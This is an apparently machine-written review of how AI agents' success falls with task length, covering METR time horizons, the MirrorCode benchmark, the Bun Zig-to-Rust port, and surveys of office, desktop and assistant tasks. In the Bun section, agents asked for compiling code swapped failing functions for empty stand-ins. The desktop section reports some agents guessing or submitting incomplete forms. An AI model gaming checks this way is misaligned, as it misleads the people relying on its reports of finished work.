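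These lengthening experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and none of them timed people doing the tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proposes testing agents repeatedly on opening portions of the same task, and planting errors to separate self-conditioning from recovery and from differences between tasks. Testing on opening portions would be harder with realistic work than with a list of numbers, because the first hour of a day-long project often produces only notes and half-finished code, and someone would have to decide whether the agent had succeeded so far.

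## Long tasks with a complete, checkable specification

Rebuilding an existing program is a clean task, like adding up a long list of numbers by hand, but it is closer to the work employers pay for. It can take a person weeks, which is longer than any task in METR's original suite. An agent that has the original program can check its own version by running both and comparing the outputs. If agents can rebuild such programs, the length of a task in human time isn't enough on its own to make them fail.

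### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

*MirrorCode* is a benchmark of such tasks that the research organization Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026. Its targets are 25 command-line programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and compression and cryptography tools. The agent has to write a new program that behaves exactly like the target. It can run the target on any input and see the output, and it has the documentation and some example tests. It can't see the source code or use the internet.

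Epoch AI runs hundreds to thousands of tests per program, and every output has to match the original program's exactly. The agent can score its code on some of the tests while it works. Epoch AI hides the rest, 34% on average, so that an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test. Epoch AI does the scoring in a separate environment without the original program, so the agent's code can't call it. Epoch AI also told an agent to try to cheat, and no attempt succeeded.

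These tasks have few of the sixteen properties that METR's raters looked for in 2025. A program scores the work, the agent can check much of it, and nothing changes while the agent thinks. But the agent does have to seek information, because it can learn some of the target's behavior only by experimenting.

Epoch AI also gave the agents far more compute than usual. Many software benchmarks cost $1 to $10 per task to run, whereas one run on a large MirrorCode program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help.

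### Success by program size

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

Success still falls with program size, even when every task has a precise specification. Epoch AI sorts the programs into small, medium and large. The Decoder reports that every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, and that no model solved a large one. Opus 4.7 averaged 56% over all 25 programs, ten of which are small. If it solved the small ones every time, it succeeded in about 27% of its attempts at the other fifteen. If it solved the small ones 80% of the time, it succeeded in 40% of its attempts at the others.

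Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper as finding at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs, which must include at least seven of the fifteen larger ones. Four more programs had a run that scored above 99%. The paper also lists pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language, among the programs that Opus 4.7 "successfully reimplemented". That seems to conflict with The Decoder's report that no model solved a large program.

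The two may use different standards of success. The paper also counts gotree, a toolkit for analyzing evolutionary trees, as successfully reimplemented, although the best versions failed one of its 2,001 tests. That test covered a rarely used command for changing date annotations.

The requirement to pass every test may make the decline with size look steeper. If tests fail independently, an agent has an even chance of passing all 2,001 only if each test fails at most 0.035% of the time. With 200 tests, each could fail ten times as often. A larger program usually has more features to test, so there are more places where one mistake can make a nearly complete program count as a failure. This is a real effect of length for a user who needs an exact replacement, but a biologist who never changes date annotations would lose nothing if only that feature were broken. Even when models fail, they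 typically pass at least 90% of the tests.

Larger programs may also be harder in other ways. The models struggled most with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code, and did particularly badly on a mathematics package and an email authentication library. Lines of code don't measure the work very well either. According to Clark, qsv_select, which selects and reorders the columns of a table, has 87,000 lines, over five times as many as gotree, which has more than 40 commands. MirrorCode compares different programs, so it can't show the effect of making one program longer without making it harder.

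### How far do these results exceed METR's time horizons?

Epoch AI believes that rebuilding gotree would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours, for $251.

METR lists no time horizon for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so any comparison has to use another model's. The previous version of Opus, 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The table shows what METR's curve predicts for gotree with these horizons and the typical slope of 0.6.

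| Assumed 50% horizon | Predicted success if gotree takes 2 weeks | Predicted success if gotree takes 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 16% | 3% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 4% |
| 55 hours | 42% | 10% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, passing every test but that one, though all of these attempts count as failures under MirrorCode's rule. The results are much better than the curve predicts if gotree takes people 17 weeks, but a few successes among many attempts would be less surprising if it takes two.

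The uncertainty about how long people would take is large enough to change the conclusion. Seventeen weeks is about three doublings from two weeks, so an agent that succeeds half the time on two-week tasks would succeed 14% of the time on 17-week ones. For the hardest programs, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives an even less precise estimate of weeks to months. Timing people would narrow the range, but paying several engineers to spend four months each on one program would be very expensive.

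Human time may also overstate how long these tasks are in METR's sense, which excludes work that people can easily divide into independent pieces. A reader of *The Epoch Brief* objected that most of the targets are collections of standard functions, which a model can write one at a time. If gotree's work divided evenly among 40 commands, each would take a person 2 to 17 hours. Epoch AI notes that the agent has to design a structure for the whole program, so the pieces aren't fully independent. But they may be independent enough for a team to finish much sooner than one engineer.

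Dividing the work doesn't by itself explain the success. An agent with a 12-hour horizon should complete about 83% of two-hour tasks, so it would have only a 0.05% chance of completing 40 of them without a failure. Either gotree's commands are much easier than METR's two-hour tasks, or the agent finds and repairs most of the pieces that fail. A working copy of the original makes these repairs possible. Ord allowed for this exception in his half-life account.

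### Precise specifications and training on similar tasks

METR thinks agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own suite, and has suggested two possible reasons, both of which could be true. One is that MirrorCode's tasks have precise specifications that an agent can check, which fits Greenblatt's claim about easy-to-check tasks. The other is that AI companies are already training models on similar tasks.

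If agents do well on the benchmark, the results can't separate these two reasons, because every task has a precise specification and asks the agent to rebuild a program from its behavior.

Tasks with a complete, checkable specification are also likely to be easy to train on. A company can turn almost any open-source program into a training task, since the original supplies the specification and the correct outputs. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* argues that companies probably train models on fewer long tasks than short ones, because long tasks are harder to create and a fixed computing budget covers fewer of them. If that is right, part of the decline in METR's data may come from a lack of practice on long tasks, and MirrorCode's tasks, which involve rebuilding programs, may be unusual in being both long and easy to practice on.

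Researchers are now building training tasks of this kind. *ProgramGym* (2026) presents environments for training agents to reproduce programs. It appeared in October, months after Epoch AI ran its tests, so it doesn't show whether the models tested had been trained on similar tasks.

Models may also have seen the original programs' source code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models solved several programs with no sign of it and failed on others despite signs of it. So memorization probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. The screen also can't detect whether models had practiced rebuilding other programs.

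Epoch AI's current leaderboard could provide a partial test. For most programs, agents have to write one version in Go, a popular language, and one in Ada, which is rare in training data. Both versions have the same target and tests, so a gap in results would show how much familiarity with a language matters. Separating METR's two reasons would take a different comparison. Researchers could have agents rebuild a program without access to the original or the visible tests, or they could give agents an equally precise specification for an unfamiliar kind of work. They would also have to keep the computing budget fixed, because MirrorCode's unusually large budgets may explain some of its results.

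### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

A large project outside a benchmark had similar advantages. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

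Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.

None of the translated code worked at first, but the agents always had a way to check it. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors for them to fix. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which were written in a third language and so could check either version. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version into the main codebase once all the tests, more than 60,000 on Linux, passed on every platform.

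Sumner supervised the agents closely for most of the 11 days. Early on, agents that shared a folder interfered with one another's work, so he had to restrict the commands they could use. When he asked for code that compiled, they replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions, and a few hours later the agents had stopped doing this. A time horizon measures what an agent can do alone, so this project can't be placed on METR's curve.

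Even this many tests didn't fully specify how Bun should behave. The new version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most were in code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran a function placed inside a check, but Rust left the whole check out of the version released to users. The function therefore didn't run, and Bun's development server failed to reload some pages correctly.

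The estimate of human time is Sumner's guess that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 6,000 hours, or about four hours per file. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the original keeps gaining features that the new version also needs. METR's contractors would probably have taken even longer, since they wouldn't have known the code.

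People outside the project can check that the result is in use. In July, Willison (2026) found Bun's Rust code inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That supports Sumner's claim that the new version works, but not his account of how much the agents did themselves.

The port is weak evidence about task length. It is one success, reported by an employee of the company that sells the model, and there is no similar project without tests to compare it with. Sumner didn't expect it to work at first, and if it had failed early he might never have written about it. The agents could also read the original source code and translate it file by file, which MirrorCode doesn't allow.

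### What matched messy tasks would add

Neither case shows that agents would have failed with a vaguer specification. To test that, researchers could give an agent a MirrorCode task without the original program, the documentation or the visible tests. The agent would have to question a client who knows what she needs but hasn't written it down. The hidden tests could still score the result, as long as they covered only what the client could have explained if asked.

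People would probably take longer on this version, so researchers would have to time people again and choose a smaller program that takes as long as the clean one. They would also need a similar pair of short tasks. Suppose an agent then solved 90% of clean one-day tasks and 60% of clean three-week tasks. If it solved 70% of messy one-day tasks and 28% of messy three-week tasks, the extra length would have lowered its log-odds of success by about 1.8 in both cases, and messiness would be a separate handicap. If it solved only 10% of the messy three-week tasks, the extra length would have lowered its log-odds more on messy tasks than on clean ones, perhaps because the agent couldn't find its mistakes in messy work. MirrorCode has measured only clean tasks, so its results fit both possibilities.

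## Length and success in office, computer-use and assistant tasks

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from software tasks or artificial exercises such as keeping a running total. Three studies from 2026 cover other work: written tasks from most US occupations, jobs on a computer desktop, and guiding a person through a practical chore. Success was lower on longer tasks in all three studies, though it barely fell in the written tasks.

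### Written tasks judged by people who do the job

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied the written tasks. Its title contrasts two ways that AI could improve. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, a better model will suddenly succeed on tasks that were just out of reach, like a wave crashing over them. If success falls gradually, a better model will succeed a little more often on tasks of every length, like a rising tide.

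The study started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. It kept the 11,768 on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in up to 700 words.

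Mertens and colleagues used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. The workers rated the answers without being told that AI had written them, and the study dropped any example that a worker found unrealistic or unrepresentative. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. About 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

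The same workers estimated how long each task would take, nearly always after reading the answers. Nobody timed people doing the tasks. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and 80% of the estimates fell between half an hour and 25 hours.

Mertens and colleagues then fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T$$

where *p* is the chance that an answer scores at least 7 and *T* is the reported time. The latest version, from July 2026, uses 60,845 ratings of 12,078 examples from 6,648 tasks and finds *β* = −0.27. When a task takes ten times as long, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points. METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling comes to 2.0 per tenfold increase, more than seven times as steep.

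| Human time | Success on the written tasks, from the fitted curve | Success if the curve had METR's typical slope and the same value at one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 19% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 3% |

Part of this small decline comes from differences between occupations. Computing and mathematical tasks took 20 hours on average and had a success rate of 56%, while office support tasks took about three hours and had a success rate of 64%. To remove such differences, Mertens and colleagues added fixed effects, which give each occupation its own baseline success rate, so that the slope compares longer and shorter tasks only within an occupation. The slope shrank from −0.24 to −0.17, so roughly 30% of the apparent effect of length came from AI doing worse in occupations with longer tasks.

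Fixed effects can't remove differences between tasks in the same occupation. If a manager's longer tasks are also vaguer than her shorter ones, the slope of −0.17 still includes the effect of vagueness.

Among computing and mathematical occupations the slope was −0.29, with a 95% interval of about −0.41 to −0.17, so software being different doesn't fully explain the contrast with METR. In half of the 22 job families the slope wasn't distinguishable from zero, though some of these had little data. Legal tasks had only 600 ratings and an interval of about −0.32 to 0.46. Healthcare practitioners had 5,235 ratings and an interval of −0.20 to 0.08, which is better evidence that length hardly matters there.

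The family slopes may still change with more data. Mertens and colleagues reported significant slopes as steep as −0.93 in the first version of the paper, which was based on about 17,000 ratings. The steepest is now −0.39, although the overall slope has changed only from −0.31 to −0.27.

### Could errors in the reported times hide a steeper slope?

If workers misjudge how long tasks take, some short tasks are counted as long and vice versa, which flattens the curve. To test how much this could matter, Mertens and colleagues used METR's data to estimate a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in task length. (This is about half of METR's own average for individual models, perhaps because combining strong and weak models flattens the curve.) They then simulated how much error in the times would flatten that slope to −0.27. The median error would have to be 5.5-fold, which they consider implausibly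 large.

The simulation probably overstates the error required. It treats the times workers reported as exact and adds errors to them, even though they already include any mistakes the workers made. The added errors make the simulated times much more spread out than the reported ones.

The spread of the reported times gives another way to estimate how much error would shrink the slope to a quarter of its true size. Random error multiplies a slope by roughly the share of the variance in measured log-time that is real, so error would have to make up three-quarters of that variance. Because 80% of the reports lie between half an hour and 25 hours, the median error would need to be only a factor of about 2.4, if errors are unrelated to true length and roughly normal on the log scale.

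Errors of that size are possible. METR thinks that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, which implies a median error of about 2.1 times. If workers judged as well as METR's researchers, their errors would have halved the slope, and the true slope would be about −0.54, still much flatter than METR's. For the true slope to be −1.08, about 80% of the tasks would really have to take between one and seven hours, a narrow range for work from so many occupations. Noisy time estimates are therefore more likely to explain part of the difference than all of it.

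Combining the models doesn't seem to explain the flat slope either. When Mertens and colleagues fitted each model separately, few of the curves were steeper. Models with over 100 billion parameters had a somewhat steeper slope than smaller ones (−0.32 compared with −0.23) because their advantage was greatest on short tasks. Models from 2025 did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Leaving out METR's very short tasks changed the estimate from METR's data only to −0.99, so those tasks don't explain the contrast either.

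### One short answer, however long the job

A more likely explanation is that the models didn't have more work to do on tasks that would take a person longer. An agent on a METR task may run hundreds of commands, any of which could go wrong. In this survey, the model wrote one answer of up to 700 words, whether the worker thought the task took half an hour or a week. The example also supplied information that a worker might have spent much of that time collecting.

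The fitted success rate falls from 63% for one-hour tasks to 57% for ten-hour tasks. If a ten-hour task consisted of ten one-hour tasks that all had to succeed independently, the rate would be about 1%, so these tasks bear little resemblance to chains of steps.

Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could also have made the slope steeper, if longer tasks need longer answers and the limit therefore hurt the models most on those tasks. They doubt that it mattered much, since 84% of answers were under 600 words. But the survey also leaves out tasks that involve opening and editing files, finding information elsewhere or going back and forth with other people, and an agent's mistakes on long jobs may accumulate during these steps.

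Grading errors could also have flattened the curve. A worker can easily tell whether a short email will do, but checking a plan based on a week of analysis might take hours. If workers accepted such plans when unsure, success on long tasks would look too high. Errors unrelated to length would flatten the curve too. If workers accepted 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a fall in the share of good answers from 90% to 30% would appear as a fall in acceptance from 75% to 45%, half the real decline.

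Mertens and colleagues argue that noise from judging only the final output is unlikely to bias their estimates much. This has some support, since the slope was the same among workers who passed all four attention checks and was no steeper for the higher quality levels (−0.26 for scores of at least 8, and −0.21 for scores of 9). But a careful worker can still overlook a mistake. If grading errors halved the slope and errors in the times halved it again, a true slope of −1.08 would appear as −0.27, and neither kind of error would need to be extreme.

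The survey is good evidence that the time a person would need for a task does little to predict whether a short written answer will be acceptable when all the information is supplied. It is much weaker evidence about agents that have to carry out the whole job. Researchers could compare the two situations directly by giving agents some of the survey's longer tasks with the real files and systems, timing people on them, and having the same workers judge the results.

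### How weak is too weak for a time horizon?

The slope of success against task length can be so flat that a time horizon stops being useful. In its comparison of domains, METR leaves out a benchmark if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies their odds of failure by less than 1.28. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but at a slope of 0.25, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks wouldn't reach 80% until the tasks were 47 times shorter, or a little over a minute long.

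Questions about videos fail this test if length means the video's running time. On the Video-MME benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly when the video was under two minutes and 67.4% when it was 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger relationship. It ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3. METR suspects that longer videos don't add steps because the questions stay about the same length. Success on the written tasks may be flat for a similar reason, since the answers stay about the same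 length. However, the video result is about the amount of footage, not how long a person takes to answer, which METR had no data on for these questions.

The slope in the written tasks is about 0.08 per doubling, less than a third of METR's minimum. Even if we doubled the slope to allow for errors in the reported times, it would still be below that minimum.

A small change in success rates can greatly change a horizon fitted to such data. In the first version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the best models of spring 2024 succeeded half the time on tasks of three to four hours. The latest version gives those models a 60% success rate at 1.5 hours and a slope of −0.31, which puts the 50% horizon at about 31 hours. That is about nine times the first estimate, although the two versions differ by only about 7 percentage points in success on a 1.5-hour task. For the same reason,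 a small improvement in success rates looks like a huge gain in task length. Mertens and colleagues calculate that task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

### Desktop tasks that people find quick and agents find hard

Computer-use benchmarks are closer to METR's tasks, because the agent has to do the whole job. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 computer desktop tasks, which take skilled people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires reading the reimbursement rules, finding amounts in receipts and bank records, recovering an employee's details from an old report, and responding to an email that arrives partway through. The scoring compares the final state of the computer with about 27 checkpoints per task, so an agent can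 earn partial credit.

Two annotators timed each task, and the researchers used these times to divide the tasks into easy (under 30 minutes), medium, and hard (over two hours) for people. They called a task hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available credit on average. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks. But of the tasks that were easy for people, 44.4% were hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy for them.

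*OSWORLD 2.0* traces these failures to timing, perception and interaction. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there after the button has moved. A person can also watch an edited video once to check that it looks right, which an agent working from occasional screenshots can't reliably do. These steps take people little time, so the time a person needs for a task doesn't reflect how hard they are for an agent.

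The evidence for the easy tasks is limited, though. If the comparison includes all 108 tasks, the percentages fit only a split of nine easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks, so four of the nine easy tasks were hard for agents. The 95% interval for that proportion is about 14% to 79%. A task also counts as "easy for agents" only if five models average more than 70% of the credit, which is a demanding standard because any five of the seven models tested include at least one that averaged only about 22%. The researchers describe the cutoffs as illustrative.

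Longer tasks were clearly harder here too, although the paper says its results don't match those of Kwa and colleagues, who found that success depended mainly on how long a task takes a human. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model in the plot exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. With METR's typical slope, an agent that completes 22% of half-hour tasks should complete about 6% of three-hour tasks. At that rate, an agent could easily fail every task in a set of a few dozen or fewer, so the decline is about what METR's curve would predict.

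The kind of task seems to greatly affect how often agents succeed at a given task length, without making success fall more slowly as tasks get longer. A 22% success rate on half-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of about seven minutes, while METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on software tasks.

### Does length get credit for the added difficulties?

Tasks in OSWorld, the predecessor of *OSWORLD 2.0*, were much shorter, with a median of about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a checked version of OSWorld and 20.6% on *OSWORLD 2.0*. If this difference were entirely due to the tasks being 48 times longer, the slope would be 0.53 per doubling, close to METR's 0.6.

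The new tasks are longer, but the researchers also looked for difficulties that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as information spread over several programs, rules that contradict one another and messages that change the task while the agent is working. Several of these resemble the properties in METR's messiness score. Any slope calculated from the two benchmarks therefore includes the effect of the new difficulties as well as the effect of length.

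The failures inside the new benchmark suggest that these difficulties do matter. The researchers read runs by three models to check whether the agent reached each difficulty and, if it did, whether that difficulty caused it to fail. Agents were weakest when they had to recover facts nobody had stated, keep track of many items, settle conflicts between sources or notice that something had changed. In a purchasing task, for example, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later correction changed the budget again, but the agent didn't update its plan.

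This analysis can't show how much of the decline with length comes from such difficulties, because the paper doesn't compare short and long tasks that have the same difficulties. Length and these difficulties may also be hard to separate in principle, because a longer task leaves more time for messages that change it.

The size of the decline also depends on how tasks are scored. The best agent earned 54.8% of the partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, and partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks even as completions approached zero. As in MirrorCode, an agent can get most of a long job right and still fail. Allowing more steps may not help, since GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Agents also spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from or repairing mistakes, which would make it harder to finish a task where many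 things can go wrong.

### Longer tasks of the same type

Comparing tasks of the same type removes some of these differences. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated home and workplace, where an AI assistant can see what a person sees but can't touch anything, so it has to tell the person what to do. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the person and turns the advice into actions such as opening a cupboard or picking up a cup.

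The benchmark has 120 tasks in six categories: guiding someone step by step, planning within limits, describing a scene to a blind user, helping with a decision, warning of mistakes and finding lost objects. A program checks whether everything is in the required state at the end of each task. The simulated person completed every task with an ideal assistant and none without an assistant, so failures come from the assistant's advice. The best of the 12 assistants tested, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on 41.7%.

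Success varied a lot between categories. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 85% of the decision tasks but only 20% of the guidance tasks. A decision task may depend on reading two price quotes correctly, whereas one guidance task involves clearing away broken glass and 14 bottles of chemicals according to safety rules. If guidance tasks tend to be longer, a simple plot of success against length would make the difference between the categories look like an effect of length.

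Wang and colleagues therefore measured length relative to other tasks in the same category. They counted the actions each task needed with an ideal assistant, then scaled the counts so that the shortest task in each category was 0 and the longest was 1. They then averaged success across categories at each point on that scale. Success still fell quickly as tasks got longer, particularly for guidance and planning.

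Like the occupation fixed effects in the survey of written tasks, this removes differences between categories but not within them. A cleanup with 14 bottles has more labels to read and more rules to remember than one with three, so each instruction may be harder to get right. The decline is better evidence for an effect of length than a comparison across categories would be, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone added steps of the same difficulty.

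The set-up itself may contribute to the decline. The assistant gets at most 32 images per turn. When a task produces more, the assistant gets the latest eight and 24 spread across the earlier ones, so it sees a smaller share of longer tasks. Mistakes of perception or memory were the first error in 70% to 86% of failed runs, depending on the model.

If forgetting caused most of the decline, giving the assistant a way to keep notes should help most on the long tasks. Wang and colleagues tried this with three models. Success rose by 5 to 15 percentage points on warning of mistakes and finding objects, the two categories that depend most on remembering earlier events. But success on planning fell by 5 points for two models and didn't change for the third, and success on guidance rose for one model and fell for another. Each category has only 20 tasks, so 5 points is a single task. These results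 are no evidence that notes solve the problem of long tasks, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

Length here is measured in actions rather than human time. Actions may better reflect how many steps a task requires, but the decline can't be compared directly with METR's slope. The simulated person also follows advice and never gets tired, which makes them an easier partner than many real people.

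### Why haven't agents taken over short tasks?

Even if agents can do software tasks that take people hours, they may not be able to take over most jobs that take minutes. In an essay written soon after METR introduced the time horizon, Epoch AI gave three reasons why agents hadn't taken over these shorter jobs. Time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, real tasks often require much better than 50% reliability, and many tasks depend on other tasks or on information that the AI doesn't have.

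The desktop results support the point about different kinds of work, and they also show how quickly an example can become outdated. Epoch AI cited the original OSWorld, on which the best system then scored a little over 40%, and expected scores above 85% by the end of that year. Opus 4.8 came close by mid-2026, with 83.5%. Yet agents still fail most tasks of under 45 minutes in the newer benchmark, so success on two-minute tasks hasn't carried over to short tasks with other difficulties.

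Epoch AI calculated that an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99%, assuming that METR's curve continues to very short tasks. On the written tasks, however, the fitted success rate is only 69% even at six minutes, and the best models in the survey never reached 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes. If success hardly depends on length, choosing shorter tasks does little to make an agent reliable. Breaking a job into pieces could even make the agent less reliable, unless someone checks each piece.

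Epoch AI uses email to illustrate the problem of missing information. A model can write a polite reply to a job offer in seconds, but it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job. It also may not know what two colleagues agreed over lunch. The time a person takes to do a task doesn't reflect this difficulty if, like METR's maintainers, they already have the information.

The survey of written tasks can't test this explanation, because every example included the information needed. Workers still rejected 40% of the answers, so missing information isn't the only obstacle. *OSWORLD 2.0* comes closer to a test, because six of its tasks require the agent to ask a simulated user about something missing or inconsistent. Some agents guessed or submitted incomplete forms instead of asking. But the need to ask didn't clearly make tasks harder. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52% on these six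 tasks and GPT-5.5 had 43%, while both averaged about 49% over the whole benchmark.

Six tasks are too few to settle the matter, and a simulated user who answers any relevant question makes missing information unusually easy to get. A fairer test would give agents the same short emails with and without the background that the recipient has. If agents did well only with the background, the obstacle would be access to information. If they did badly even with it, connecting them to calendars and records wouldn't be enough.

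## Human time and the difficulty that AI results reveal

The desktop and written tasks show that human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. Researchers can measure the mismatch by estimating each task's difficulty from which AI systems solve it and comparing that difficulty with human time.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Exam designers face a similar problem. A student who answers 30 of 50 questions correctly could be strong or weak, depending on how hard the questions were. But the designers can't tell how hard a question is from the share of students who get it right unless they know how strong those students were. Item-response models estimate both at once. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each AI *j* has an ability *A* and each task *i* has a difficulty *D*, and

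$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = A_j - D_i$$

where *p* is the AI's chance of completing the task. An AI whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher the chance is 88%.

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most probable. A task gets a high difficulty if even AIs that do well on other tasks fail it, and an AI gets a high ability if it completes tasks that most others fail. The AIs don't all have to attempt the same tasks. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so a difficulty of 3 means nothing until someone ties the scale to something familiar, such as human time.

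A two-parameter version also gives each task a discrimination parameter, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. A task has low discrimination if strong AIs are only slightly more likely to complete it than weak ones, perhaps because success depends partly on luck.

The estimated difficulty includes anything that makes AIs fail. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted a Rasch model to 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They warn that the model's difficulty estimates may reflect how strictly a task is scored, whether it is possible at all and whether models have seen it before. The instructions for one task, from SWE-bench Verified, lacked necessary information, according to an OpenAI audit. Agents completed it only 9% of the time, and its estimated difficulty was higher than that of 90% of the benchmark's tasks. A messiness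 rating might have picked up the missing information, but a Rasch model counts it as part of the task's difficulty.

### Why adjusting for this difficulty can't test length

Suppose someone wants to know whether length still matters among equally difficult tasks. The table shows four invented tasks and how often an AI with an ability of 1 would complete them.

| Task | Human time | Estimated difficulty | Chance of success |
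|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | −1 | 88% |
| B | 1 hour | 1 | 50% |
| C | 8 hours | 1 | 50% |
| D | 8 hours | 3 | 12% |

Tasks A and B take people equally long, but the AI is much more likely to complete A. On average it succeeds on 69% of the one-hour tasks and 31% of the eight-hour tasks, so length predicts failure. But B and C, which differ in length, are equally difficult, and the AI completes each half the time. In a regression that included both difficulty and length, length would have no effect.

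We could learn nothing about length from that result, because the model defines difficulty as the only property of a task that an AI's success depends on. Task C might be hard only because eight hours of work contains many chances to fail, and B might be hard because its instructions are vague. The regression result would be the same if C were hard for some other reason.

Using difficulty estimates from one group of AIs to predict the success of another doesn't remove the problem, because the estimates already include any effect length had on the first group. Adding length might still improve the predictions if it affected some AIs more than others, or if there were too few results to estimate difficulty well. But in neither case would the improvement show how much of the overall decline comes from length. Adjusting for messiness avoids this problem if the raters judge tasks without using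 AI results.

A more useful measure is the share of the variation in difficulty that task length explains. In the example, the average difficulty is 0 for the one-hour tasks and 2 for the eight-hour tasks. The variance of these two averages is 1, and the variance of the four individual difficulties is 2, so length explains half of the variance. The other half comes from differences between tasks of the same length.

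### A curve from human time to difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian examined this relationship using 26 AIs and the 228 tasks in METR's suite from January 2026. In slightly simplified notation, their main model is

$$D_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + u_{F(i)} + e_i$$

Here *f* is a smooth curve that gives the usual difficulty of tasks that take humans time *t*, *u* is the extra difficulty shared by a task's family, such as crosswords of different sizes, and *e* is the remainder specific to that task. METR's method in effect assumes that *f* is a straight line. The model also allows repeated runs by the same AI on the same task to agree more often than chance would predict.

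The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat region is hard to reconcile with a constant chance of failure per minute of human work. At a constant rate, an AI that completed half of two-minute tasks would complete 0.003% of thirty-minute ones. For the AI to complete both about equally often, its chance of failure per minute would have to be roughly fifteen times as high on the two-minute tasks.

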